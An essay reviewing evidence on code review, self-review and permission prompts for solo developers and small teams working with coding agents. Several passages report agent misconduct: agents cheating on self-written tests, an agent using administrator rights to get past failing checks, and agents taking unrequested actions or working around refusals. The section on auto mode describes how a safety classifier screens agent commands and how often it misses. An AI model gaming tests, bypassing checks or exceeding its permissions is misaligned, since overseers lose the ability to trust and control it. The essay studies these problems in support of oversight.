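Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton, who found that review became slower and more demanding at the typical firm in their sample. The company with the mandate shows that rubber-stamping can still happen where managers count merges, and Chen and Stratton's forecast gives managers a reason to count them. In their model, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. A firm can speed up review by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by just approving them sooner, and Woodruff points out that both look the same on a dashboard.

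### How many faults get through?

Measuring the share of faults that reviewers catch requires knowing how many faults there were. Researchers can measure it directly by planting known defects in a set of changes, giving the changes to developers who don't know where the defects are, and counting the ones they find. None of the studies above did this. Chen and Stratton, Duma and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Zhong and colleagues all worked from records of ordinary projects, which don't include faults that nobody noticed. Their results therefore can't show what share of bugs reviewers catch in agent-written code, or even whether they catch most or few of them.

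Some indirect evidence favours review. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after agents arrived, although each developer was sending out far more code. Woodruff infers that reviewers are catching the additional faults, and that changes are queuing because review is working as a safeguard. He may be right, but changes also get stuck when a reviewer is on holiday or sends them back over a variable name, and the gap between pull requests and finished tasks includes these delays too. Woodruff also cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor guide to outages, on which the study has no data. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages from AI-generated changes that had led the company to require a senior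 engineer's approval for such code.

At the company with the mandate, people commented less and approved more, yet the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did the share they had to fix after merging. The automated reviewers may have taken over the work successfully, or people may not have been catching much in their comments to begin with. Faults may also have gone unnoticed, since developers revert only the changes they know to be bad. A booking site, for example, might accept expired discount codes for months before anyone compares the totals.

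The number of bad changes can also grow while the rate stays flat. The company's developers merged up to 1.5 times as many pull requests once they had used AI for a while. At the same rate, up to 1.5 times as many bad changes would reach users, and more hotel owners, for example, could have guests paying the wrong price.

This evidence doesn't prove the third premise of the self-discipline argument, that someone who looked would have noticed most bad changes. It casts more doubt on the assumption that a developer can simply decide to look. Agarwal and colleagues' merged pull requests suggest that developers did decide to look, and started reviewing agents' work about as often as human work. The firms in Chen and Stratton's sample kept their standards by spending far more labour on review and accepting longer waits. Where a company insisted on keeping the speed as well, its reviewers fell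 back on approving changes without comment. Developers can review agents' code carefully, but doing so takes up much of the time the agent saved.

That fits Zechner's version of the argument, which sets a daily limit on generated code, better than Ptacek's, which asks developers to merge only what they understand and lets them decide how much to generate. Agarwal and colleagues reach a related view in a theory of code review drawn from 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads. Their central claim is that AI has no fixed effect on software quality, and that the effect depends on how much expertise people bring to review and how the team organises it. Advocates of discipline could cite this in support, but the theory summarises what developers believe and write about, and people who post about code review probably care about it more than most.

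### Do these results apply to one to five developers?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from settings unlike a small team. The firms Chen and Stratton studied average about 1,100 engineers. Duma et al. and Zhong et al. chose open-source projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), which often attract strangers willing to comment. None of these samples would include a private booking site with one developer.

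Small companies had an advantage in speed before agents arrived. Graphite's *state of code review 2024* (2024), based on about six million pull requests from July 2023 to June 2024, found that small companies shipped code three times faster than large ones and attributed the difference to code review. Graphite sells review tools, and it excluded organisations with fewer than two active developers. Speed also doesn't show that reviews were thorough, because two founders who sit at the same table can approve each other's work as quickly as they can settle a question.

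Chen and Stratton found that someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews at the firms they studied. If the firms had picked reviewers at random, the figure would have been 17.2%. This finding probably matters more in a small team than in a large one. Woodruff concludes that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system, which a firm can't increase quickly by hiring. On a team of three, often only one person knows the payment code. Either that person reviews what their own agent wrote, as Agarwal and colleagues found in 40.1% of cases, or a colleague reviews it while learning how payments work.

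A solo developer has only the first arrangement, and it works only while they still know the code. When an agent writes the changes, the developer has to learn the code by reading it instead of writing it, so each change they skim leaves them less able to judge the next one. Agarwal and colleagues found enough developers worried about this that they included it in their theory as "comprehension debt".

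Adding people doesn't reduce each person's reading time if each of them brings an agent. Five developers whose agents each change 2,000 lines a day have 10,000 lines to read between them. At the assumed pace, that takes 33 hours and 20 minutes in total, which is still 6 hours and 40 minutes each. If both the developer who requested a change and one colleague read it, the daily reading time doubles to 13 hours and 20 minutes each.

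A large firm can shift engineers from writing to reviewing, but in a small team the same few people do both. It is therefore more useful for a small team to work out how much code it can review in the time it has. At 300 lines an hour, someone who can spare ninety minutes a day for careful reading can cover about 450 lines. Anything the agent writes beyond that has to wait until the next day or ship unread.

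## Who checks the work when there is only one developer?

A solo developer who generates only as much code as they can read still has nobody to check their judgement. Suppose the developer of the booking site asks for a 20% discount code, and the agent takes 20% off the whole bill, including the tourist tax that each hotel collects for the city. The developer, who has always thought of the bill as a single number, reads the code, finds that it does what they asked, and merges it. A colleague who knew about hotel taxes would probably have asked whether the discount should apply to the tourist tax.

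### What a second developer adds

In *Party of One for Code Review!*, Beck traces the value of a second reader to Fagan's inspections at IBM, which relied on the idea that other people can see problems the author can't. The colleague in the tax example catches the mistake because they don't share the developer's assumptions about a bill, and might catch it even if they were the weaker programmer.

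A colleague also makes it harder to skip the review, because someone is waiting for the author's explanation. Beck, a veteran programmer who now works alone with an agent, misses "the social pressure to explain my thinking out loud" and says it always improved the thinking.

Reviewing each other's work also keeps two developers' understanding of the system consistent. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes in *64 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*, recalls that changing a colleague's storage code used to mean reading it and asking its author questions. He says much of that time was wasted, but some of it helped the two people find out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. An agent can now make the change without anyone asking those questions. Osmani concludes that this part of review doesn't exist for solo developers because they have no colleague to keep informed,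 but it matters if the developer falls ill during the holiday season and someone else has to fix the booking site.

Finally, a colleague can reject a change. A solo developer can too, but is also the person who wants the feature finished. Colleagues don't always use this power. Beck admits that he has approved changes he had no time to understand, and that he felt both relieved and uneasy when others did the same for him.

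### Is it the developer's own work?

Agarwal and colleagues' figures for independent review depended on whether the developer who sets an agent to work counts as the reviewer or the author of its code. The better classification depends on where the mistake is. The developer is a fairly independent reviewer when the agent implements a sound request incorrectly, but not when the request itself was wrong, because the mistake is then their own.

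Osmani argues that agent-written code is harder to review because the agent's reasoning usually disappears once the diff is ready. He cites a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A colleague reviewing the code would have to reconstruct what the change was for. A solo developer has an advantage here because they wrote the request.

Beck wants a check of the form "You asked for X. This code does Y. Are you sure?" A lone developer can do this fairly well, especially with the request written down beside the diff. The developer would notice if the agent ignored the expiry date, but not if it followed the request and wrongly discounted the tourist tax.

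### The rule that nobody approves their own change

Accountants have long divided work so that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it, a practice called separation of duties. Software teams apply it by protecting the main branch, so that the hosting service blocks a change from being merged until someone other than its author approves it. GitHub, for example, doesn't let people approve their own pull requests.

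SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for securing the software supply chain, reserves its highest level, level 4, for projects where two trusted persons review every change to a protected branch. An earlier version of the standard defines trusted persons as those with authority to maintain the project, and SLSA gives an example of a project that has only one. Such a project can't reach level 4, however carefully its maintainer reviews the code.

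SLSA (2025) describes two-party review as the strongest protection against tampering with source code, but very difficult for small projects. The requirement was so controversial that it had been postponed. The compromise was to require it only at the highest level, so that a single maintainer could still reach the first three.

The rule is mainly meant to stop one person, or someone who has stolen that person's account, from slipping in a malicious change. Catching honest mistakes is a side benefit. A solo developer therefore has neither a second opinion on the tax nor this defence against a stolen account.

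An agent doesn't replace the missing second reviewer. If it opens pull requests from its own account, the developer can approve them and the record will show two accounts, but one person has still requested and approved the change. Letting the agent approve the developer's changes is no better, since whoever controls the developer's laptop probably controls the agent too. If the developer turns on required approvals anyway, every merge will stall until they use their administrator rights to override the rule, which is how Meiklejohn's agent got past his failing checks.

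Auditors often see companies that are too small to separate duties, and they generally look for compensating controls, which are other measures that reduce the same risk. These might include a log of changes that the developer can't edit, automatic checks that must pass before a merge, and a later review of the log by someone who doesn't write the code. Which controls are enough depends on the auditor and what the software handles. A business partner who reads the log once a month wouldn't notice the mistake with the tourist tax, but might notice a deployment nobody asked for.

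The evidence on hiring an outside approver is discouraging, though it is dated and concerns code that people wrote. In 2019 DORA, a long-running research programme on how companies deliver software, reported that teams which needed approval from a manager or an outside board delivered more slowly, and it found no evidence that fewer of their changes failed. DORA recommended review by teammates, backed by automatic checks. These findings are correlations from surveys, but it is plausible that a stranger who approves changes without knowing the system would add delay and catch little.

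A solo developer can still use one part of separation of duties. Companies often prevent the people who write code from changing production directly. Similarly, the developer can let the agent write code but be the only one who holds the deployment credentials. This isolation limits the harm the agent can do through its actions, but the developer still has to find the mistakes in the code alone.

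### How well do people review their own code?

The Personal Software Process (PSP), a course Watts Humphrey published in 1995, is the nearest thing to a controlled trial of self-discipline in programming. It taught programmers to measure and improve their work. They logged their time and every mistake, and reviewed their design and code before testing. The result is an unusually detailed record of programmers trying to check their own work.

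In *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, Vallespir and Nichols (2016) analysed the logs of 92 programmers who took the course between 2005 and 2010. They used each programmer's last three exercises, when they were applying the whole method. On average, programmers caught 62% of their coding mistakes when they reviewed their code and 53% of their design mistakes when they reviewed their design. Nearly a quarter of all mistakes remained when testing began.

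These figures are probably a little high, because the programmers kept the logs themselves, so mistakes nobody found aren't in the total, and the exercises were small enough to finish in an afternoon. Even so, catching more than half of one's own mistakes by reading is a respectable result and suggests that self-review has some value.

These reviews were slow and systematic. Vallespir and Nichols recommend waiting between an hour and a day before starting, because people who review too soon see what they expect to see. They advise printing the code and reading all of it once for each item on a checklist, looking only for that kind of mistake. A sitting should cover at most 200 to 300 lines, at no more than 200 lines an hour. At that rate, a developer with ninety minutes a day can review 300 lines a day, and an agent's 2,000 lines would take ten hours.

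The checklist needs to change too. PSP programmers built theirs from their own past mistakes, because people tend to repeat them. When an agent writes the code, the developer needs a list of the mistakes that agent tends to make, and these may change when the company behind it releases a new model. The developer can still make mistakes in the request, and PSP's separate design review is the best suited to catching those. Vallespir and Nichols note that design mistakes are more likely to slip through a code review than a design review.

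### Do they keep it up?

Solo developers mostly don't check their own work, at least when left alone. In *A controlled experiment on the effects of PSP training*, Prechelt and Unger (1999) gave 55 graduate students the same programming task. Some had just taken a course in the Personal Software Process (PSP), and the others had taken ordinary programming courses. The instructions reminded students to use what they had learned about avoiding defects, and each failed acceptance test reduced their 50-mark payment by 10 marks.

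Only 10 of the 29 PSP-trained students kept a log. One said afterwards, "I should really have performed a code review, but I didn't." Prechelt and Unger, who had taught the course and believed in it, concluded that most of the group had used few or none of its techniques. From watching about a hundred students, they estimated that a third would go on to use PSP regularly and that another third seemed to lack the self-control to do so.

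The training still seems to have helped. On difficult but legitimate inputs, the PSP group's programs were right 83% of the time on average, compared with 48% for the others. The groups differed little on ordinary inputs. But the students who kept logs were not the stronger ones. They took longer to finish, and four of the five PSP students who gave up on the task had kept a log. Prechelt and Unger suspect that weaker programmers keep using the method because they need it more, which would make confident developers the most likely to drop it.

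Eighteen months after their own course, all three PSP teachers had also dropped most of the standard method and kept the parts they found useful. In *Experience Report* (Prechelt, Unger and Gramberg, 1997), they write that using PSP properly takes more discipline "than many people appear to be able to come up with". For people who struggle, they suggest better tools or a group of colleagues who keep each other motivated.

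A trial at a maker of flight simulators supports the advice about colleagues. El Emam, Shostak and Madhavji (1998), in *Implementing Concepts from the Personal Software Process in an Industrial Setting*, taught measurement and code review to 28 volunteers, and tried to recruit people from the same teams so that they could support each other. Sixteen had the chance to use the methods in their real work, and 13 engineers were still using them seven months later. Before the trial, the researchers had interviewed four programmers who had learned the Personal Software Process (PSP) at university and then taken jobs elsewhere. None of them used it. They blamed overtime, having to collect data without proper tools, and workplaces where rescuing a failing project earned more admiration than preventing the failure. They also found it hard to keep using PSP alone when the rest of the team didn't.

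Meyer (2021), in *Time to resurrect PSP?*, attributes PSP's decline to its old-fashioned sequence of separate phases and thinks its core, including the logs, is as relevant as ever. He may be right about the method's value, but the experiments show that people can be taught to review their own code, believe that reviewing works, and still stop within weeks. This is a serious problem for the view that safety is mostly a matter of self-discipline, especially for solo developers, who have no group to keep them going. Two solo developers with separate projects could at least agree to ask each other every Friday what they had merged without reading.

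### Developers who ship without reading

Some experienced developers no longer try to read all the code and instead check it in other ways. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who works alone and ships around 40 pull requests a day. He runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel and has largely given up reviewing their code. Instead, he puts his effort into detailed plans, which the agents follow for hours at a time. An automated gate called No Mistakes checks the code before it merges, and he steps in when an agent gets stuck.

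With this arrangement, a person thinks about the purpose of each change, but does so before the code exists. This helps fairly well with the solo developer's main weakness, since the tourist tax is easier to notice in a written plan than on line 340 of a diff. Osmani reports how much Kun Chen ships but not how many faults reach users, and warns that Kun Chen has neither a large team nor an ageing codebase.

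Stannard's *Software 2.0* is more specific about when this can work. He rarely reads the code of ShellSyntaxTree, a program that splits shell commands into their parts. His AI assistant, Netclaw, uses it to decide whether a command matches one the user has already approved. A mistake could let Netclaw, which has thousands of active installations, run a command the user never approved.

He gives three reasons for trusting the agents with it. The job is narrow, because the program only describes a command's structure and reports when a command is too complicated to analyse. He can check the work quickly by running thousands of real commands through the program in under a minute and comparing the results with the expected answers. He also owns the assistant that uses it, so he sees failures quickly and adds each one to the collection. He still gets regressions, which usually take a day or two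 to work out.

Stannard doesn't think most projects qualify. He says developers should read most of the code that models write, and that applications for end users, which handle personal data and secrets and connect to other systems, are hard to verify with reasonable effort. The booking site is one of these applications, but its discount arithmetic is an exception. A program could try every combination of discount code, date and room price and confirm that no total falls below zero and that the tax never changes. The developer could then skim that part of the code and save their ninety minutes for the login page.

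A three-person team at StrongDM, a company that makes access-control software, forbids people to write or review code. Willison visited the team in October 2025, three months after it formed, and describes its work in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026). He was struck that the team was building software to manage user permissions, the last thing he would have expected anyone to leave without human review.

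StrongDM's first problem was that agents can cheat on tests they write themselves, such as by writing one that always passes. The team therefore describes what a user should be able to do in "scenarios" and often stores them outside the code, where the coding agents can't see them. Another model judges the results. The team then estimates what share of all the attempts would have satisfied the user, rather than checking whether every test passed.

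The team had agents build working imitations of six outside services, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. Simulated users can work through thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting the real services' limits, and the team can test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real ones.

The setup is ingenious but expensive to copy. The team's rule of thumb was that each of its three engineers should spend at least $1,000 a day on model use. The agents also built the imitations largely from the services' public documentation, so where Okta behaves differently from its documentation, the imitation may be wrong and the scenarios will pass anyway. Willison describes the method but not its record in production, so his account isn't yet evidence that the method catches as much as a careful reader would.

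The case with the best-documented outcome is Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, had agents translate it from one programming language to another in 11 days. According to Willison, the change added more than a million lines, which one person reading full-time at PSP's pace would need over two years to get through. Sumner relied on a test suite with a million assertions and on agents that criticised each other's work. When something went wrong, he corrected the process that produced the code instead of the code itself. Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. But he started with existing tests and a working program to compare with, neither of which is available for a new discount feature.

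### Can an AI reviewer stand in for the colleague?

An AI reviewer is the cheapest substitute for a human reviewer and the one that most resembles a colleague. Beck has tried CodeRabbit, whose maker sponsored his newsletter at the time. He uses its summaries and diagrams to see what a change actually did, and hopes to train it to warn him when the structure of the code becomes too tangled for him or the agent to work with. He calls it "a very thorough checklist that can read code". It doesn't push back or offer its own ideas as a human partner would, and he would still rather work with a human.

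*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' pull requests on GitHub that received comments only from AI reviewers with those that received comments only from people. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests with only AI comments and 68.4% of the 1,176 with only human comments. They closed 34.9% and 21.6%, respectively, without merging. The researchers also searched the AI comments on the 98 closed pull requests in the AI-only group for words that suggest a serious problem, such as crashes or security holes. In 60% of those pull requests, at most 30% of the comments contained such words.

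The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not replace them. This is sensible, but their numbers support it only weakly. Merging a change doesn't prove it is good, and a reviewer that exposed bad changes would also lower the merge rate. Maintainers may also comment only on the changes that interest them, leaving the others to be reviewed only by bots and never merged. Since the researchers didn't apply the word search to AI-reviewed changes that developers merged, they can't show that noisy comments caused the rest to fail.

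A small company ran a more practical test by turning on four AI reviewers at once. In *Best AI Code Reviewer in 2026?*, v.j.k. analysed their 679 comments on 146 merged pull requests over three and a half weeks. The comments pointed to 617 different places in the code, and 576 of these (93.4%) drew comments from only one tool. Two tools agreed on 37 places, three agreed on 4, and all four agreed on none. v.j.k. works for Sentry, which makes one of the four tools, although Osmani presents the result as not coming from a vendor. v.j.k. discloses the affiliation and has published the anonymised data.

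The 93.4% figure is easy to overread because it counts two tools as agreeing only if they flagged the same line. Two comments about one bug, a few lines apart, count as separate discoveries. The tools were also checking for different things. CodeRabbit alone made 281 comments, many of them about formatting and documentation. *I Pointed Copilot, CodeRabbit, and Claude Sub-Agents at the Same 30 PRs*, Imoto's comparison of three AI reviewers, found 22% agreement, so the exact figure clearly depends on the setup. Still, a second tool will probably find things the first one missed. The third and fourth tools also found new things, which suggests that a fifth would have found more.

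One tool noticed that a lock meant to prevent duplicate records did nothing when the record didn't exist yet. v.j.k. doubts that two hours of staring at the code would have revealed the problem. The company's developers fixed 118 of Greptile's 120 findings and rejected none. By contrast, an earlier analysis cited by Chowdhury and colleagues found that developers acted on 60% of human comments but at most 19.2% of those from AI reviewers. The newer tools may be better, and this team was paying close attention because it was running a trial. The share of comments acted on is also a flawed measure, because a developer who applied every suggestion without thinking would give the tool a perfect score.

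More reviewers also give the developer more to read. Poulemanos, who works alone on an open-source project, reports in *I let four AI code reviewers fight over my PRs* that one of his pull requests collected 72 comments with no other person taking part. At the company in v.j.k.'s test, a typical change went through five or six rounds of comments and fixes. Two of the tools used a neutral grey square to mark a change that had problems. The square looks harmless among green ticks, and the developers nearly merged a faulty change because of it. An AI reviewer can point out a fault, but somebody still has to read the comment and decide to hold the change back, and a solo developer who is too tired to read the diff can skip the comments as well.

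### What if the checks share the agent's mistake?

Tests check code independently only if they come from a different source. An agent that mistakenly applies a discount to the tax will also write a test that expects the discounted tax, and the test will pass. v.j.k. reports a real case in which code and tests shared a false assumption, although it isn't clear who wrote the tests. A data synchronisation job skipped every record for two weeks because the code wrongly assumed that the data source returned a simple list. The tests passed because their stand-in for the source did return one. An AI reviewer eventually spotted the problem.

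StrongDM's hidden scenarios and Bun's older test suite both address this problem, but two people can use a simpler method. When Willison and Alex Garcia fixed security holes that three AI models had found in their database tool Datasette, they split most of the issues so that one person produced a test exposing the flaw and the other produced the repair. Both used agents, running different models. A solo developer can copy part of this by writing the expected results by hand before the agent starts. For the discount, these could be five sample bills worked out on paper. This takes fifteen minutes, and the agent can't change the answers to fit its code unless it can edit the file they are in.

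Related models may also miss the same faults. Osmani warns that when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a third judges the result, all three can confidently agree on the same mistake, especially if they come from the same family. He argues this from how the models are made and doesn't measure it. The test of four tools shows that they report different things, but not whether there are faults that all of them miss. Choosing a reviewer from a different company than the coding agent is a simple precaution, provided the two run on different models.

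Defenders of these methods reply that reading code was never as good a check as its reputation suggested. Willison came to this view reluctantly. He suspected that working well with agents required a sense of when not to read closely, which he found "deeply uncomfortable" (Willison, 2025). *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026) recounts that by May 2026 he trusted Claude Code to get simple, familiar jobs right and no longer reviewed them, but felt guilty about using the results in production. In August he wrote that reading every line had never been the best way to validate a change. He thought it mattered more that a developer could give an agent clear instructions and then "confidently verify" that it had carried them out.

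The PSP results partly support him. If trained people following a checklist miss about four in ten of their own coding mistakes, reading can't be the only check. But those programmers tested their work after reviewing it, and their results don't suggest that they could have skipped the review. *PR review when everyone has LLMs* argues that developers in 2026 still need some connection to the code, because the code is what runs. A solo developer also has a practical reason to keep that connection, since nobody else can repair the site when the agent can't.

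None of these checks would have caught the problem with the tourist tax unless somebody had thought of the tax. Osmani says that a model reviews the code in front of it and rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down, and he doesn't expect that to change soon. A second developer might have noticed, but so might a hotel owner, who knows the tax rules better than either developer. Even when one person writes all the code, other people are usually involved in the product. Before the agent starts, the developer can send one of the hotels the five sample bills and ask whether they look right.

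## Do people stay attentive when an agent asks permission for each step?

The checks a solo developer can use in place of a colleague all examine code. The permission prompt is the main human check against harmful actions, such as an agent altering the live bookings table while it works. Self-discipline is enough to keep a small team safe only if developers can answer these prompts carefully, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

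### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on this question so far. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

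Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also ran the commands through the classifier behind auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, 110 dangerous commands got past both. Having these testers check whatever the classifier allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to just 943.

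The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have approved commands more quickly from the start. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

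Anthropic sells the product that replaces the prompts, and it benefits when customers leave agents running for longer. The setting probably also made people look less attentive than they are. A tester in somebody else's practice environment has much less to lose than the developer of the booking site, who would have to explain the missing reservations to the hotels. Willison accepted the basic finding about constant confirmations, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

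Two independent sources suggest that people can do much better in other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock.

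| Source | Who decided | How common bad requests were | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people asked about every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a browser game | About 34% of commands | About two thirds |

These figures don't measure the same ability. Some of the extra actions in Yan's experiment were harmless enough that a person might sensibly allow them. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Players in the game were told to look for threats, and only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Still, people did far better when problems were frequent and they had reason to expect them. A developer at work is closer to the testers' situation, because nearly every prompt is harmless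 and nobody warns the developer when one isn't.

### What approval rates can and can't show

In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show that. Suppose the agent on the booking site asks about 100 commands, three of them dangerous. A developer who reads them all and refuses those three has the same approval rate as one who reads none and refuses three at random, but the second will most likely let all the dangerous commands through.

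The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. After 50 prompts, testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands, little more than the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but the testers seem to have barely distinguished dangerous commands from others by then.

Many developers have stopped answering permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

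Some developers who approve an agent's actions automatically may be watching its overall work instead of checking each step, so automatic approval isn't necessarily neglect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage records showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. In the paper's own survey of 203 developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Watching works when an agent goes in the wrong direction over several minutes, but a command that empties a table can finish before anyone can stop it.

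*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information to judge. The reports show that people sometimes explicitly approve the command that causes the damage. They can't show how risky either kind of approval is, because they leave out the sessions where nothing went wrong.

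### Why attention lapses

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for a rare event "vigilance". They have studied it since the Second World War, when radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. A developer answering an agent's permission prompts has a similar job, while also trying to write software.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems. They found that people become complacent, and stop checking a system closely, when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. They also found that both individuals and teams show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when it is wrong, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. The review predates coding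 agents by more than a decade, but telling developers to concentrate harder resembles the kind of instruction that failed with earlier automated systems.

People also pay less attention to a security warning on a computer or phone each time they see it. Changing the warning's appearance slows this decline but doesn't stop it. When most warnings are false alarms, ignoring them saves time and usually does no harm, and people find it easier to click through the next warning each time nothing goes wrong.

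Some developers say that repeated permission requests wear down their attention or patience. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third read each request and found it exhausting.

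In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. But 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers caught fewer of the plainly dangerous commands than that answer would suggest. This may be partly because they had less at stake than people at their own jobs, but people also tend to overestimate how careful they are.

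### Is it a failing of character?

Inattention to prompts does not seem to be mainly a lack of self-discipline, because developers who review code carefully are not clearly more careful about approving actions. Wu and colleagues asked the same people about both. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. A difference that small could easily be chance.

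Developers who knew about the risks weren't more attentive either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more of these approvals than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

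These are self-reports, and as Wu and colleagues note, approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it can be reasonable. Developers who know more about incidents may also be better at telling which commands need attention. But the survey provides no evidence that developers who review code carefully are equally careful with permission prompts.

The habit of inspecting diffs did carry over. Developers who had it were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings, or access to secrets and personal data without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Some people may also be thorough about everything. Character would then matter, though apparently not enough to make careful code reviewers as a group stand out.

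Permission prompts also give even careful readers too little information to decide well, because they usually show the command but not its effects. On the booking site, a prompt to run the tests looks the same whether the tests will empty a practice database or the live one, so an attentive developer could still approve the deletion of every booking.

A refusal is also ambiguous, because rejecting one command doesn't necessarily rule out the goal behind it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach avoided what they had meant to forbid.

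Inattention therefore looks like a predictable result of the design. A permission prompt appears whether or not the developer is tired, so it seems to count as infrastructure by the test that Meiklejohn's steel bar suggested. But it protects nothing unless the developer reads and understands it, which is a habit. The self-discipline argument is weaker here than it was for code, because a developer with too much code to read can leave the pull request until morning, but putting off a permission prompt stops the agent halfway through its task.

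### Why do people push back on plans?

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic reads the gap as a sign that people look harder at plans. That is plausible, but plans may also be wrong more often than commands are dangerous, and users can reject a plan just because they want a different design. For example, the developer of the booking site might reject three plans in a row because the discount field is on the wrong page.

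Even so, developers seem better prepared to judge a plan than a permission prompt. A plan describes what the agent has understood, which they can compare with what they asked for. To judge a prompt, they often have to look up the machine's settings. Wu and colleagues found that developers mostly intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

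*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes existing tools that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about the whole plan. The coding agent Devin, for example, asks for approval twice, at the plan and at the pull request.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In Yan's experiment, another group set rules in advance for broad kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 in the group that had to decide on everything, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions put to them, compared with 40.3% in that group. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they were already in control. Part of the gap may also exist because people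 who chose "never" for a kind of action didn't see prompts about it, so only people who hadn't ruled it out were asked.

Plans also leave out details that can make an action harmful. "Add a discount column and update the checkout page" is a sensible plan for the booking site, but it doesn't specify whether the agent will alter a practice database or the real one. A developer can approve it after careful thought and still lose the bookings, so checking the plan can't replace controlling the commands the agent runs.

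### What automatic approval checks

Auto mode takes most of those decisions away from the developer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that actions that only read or search go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because developers can inspect and reverse them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It compares what a command would do with what the user asked for, and blocks actions such as irreversibly destroying data, sending it to outsiders or skipping safeguards on shared systems. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent's justifications can't influence its decision. Because edits inside the project skip the classifier, auto mode protects only against harm from the agent's actions, not from the code it writes.

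Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

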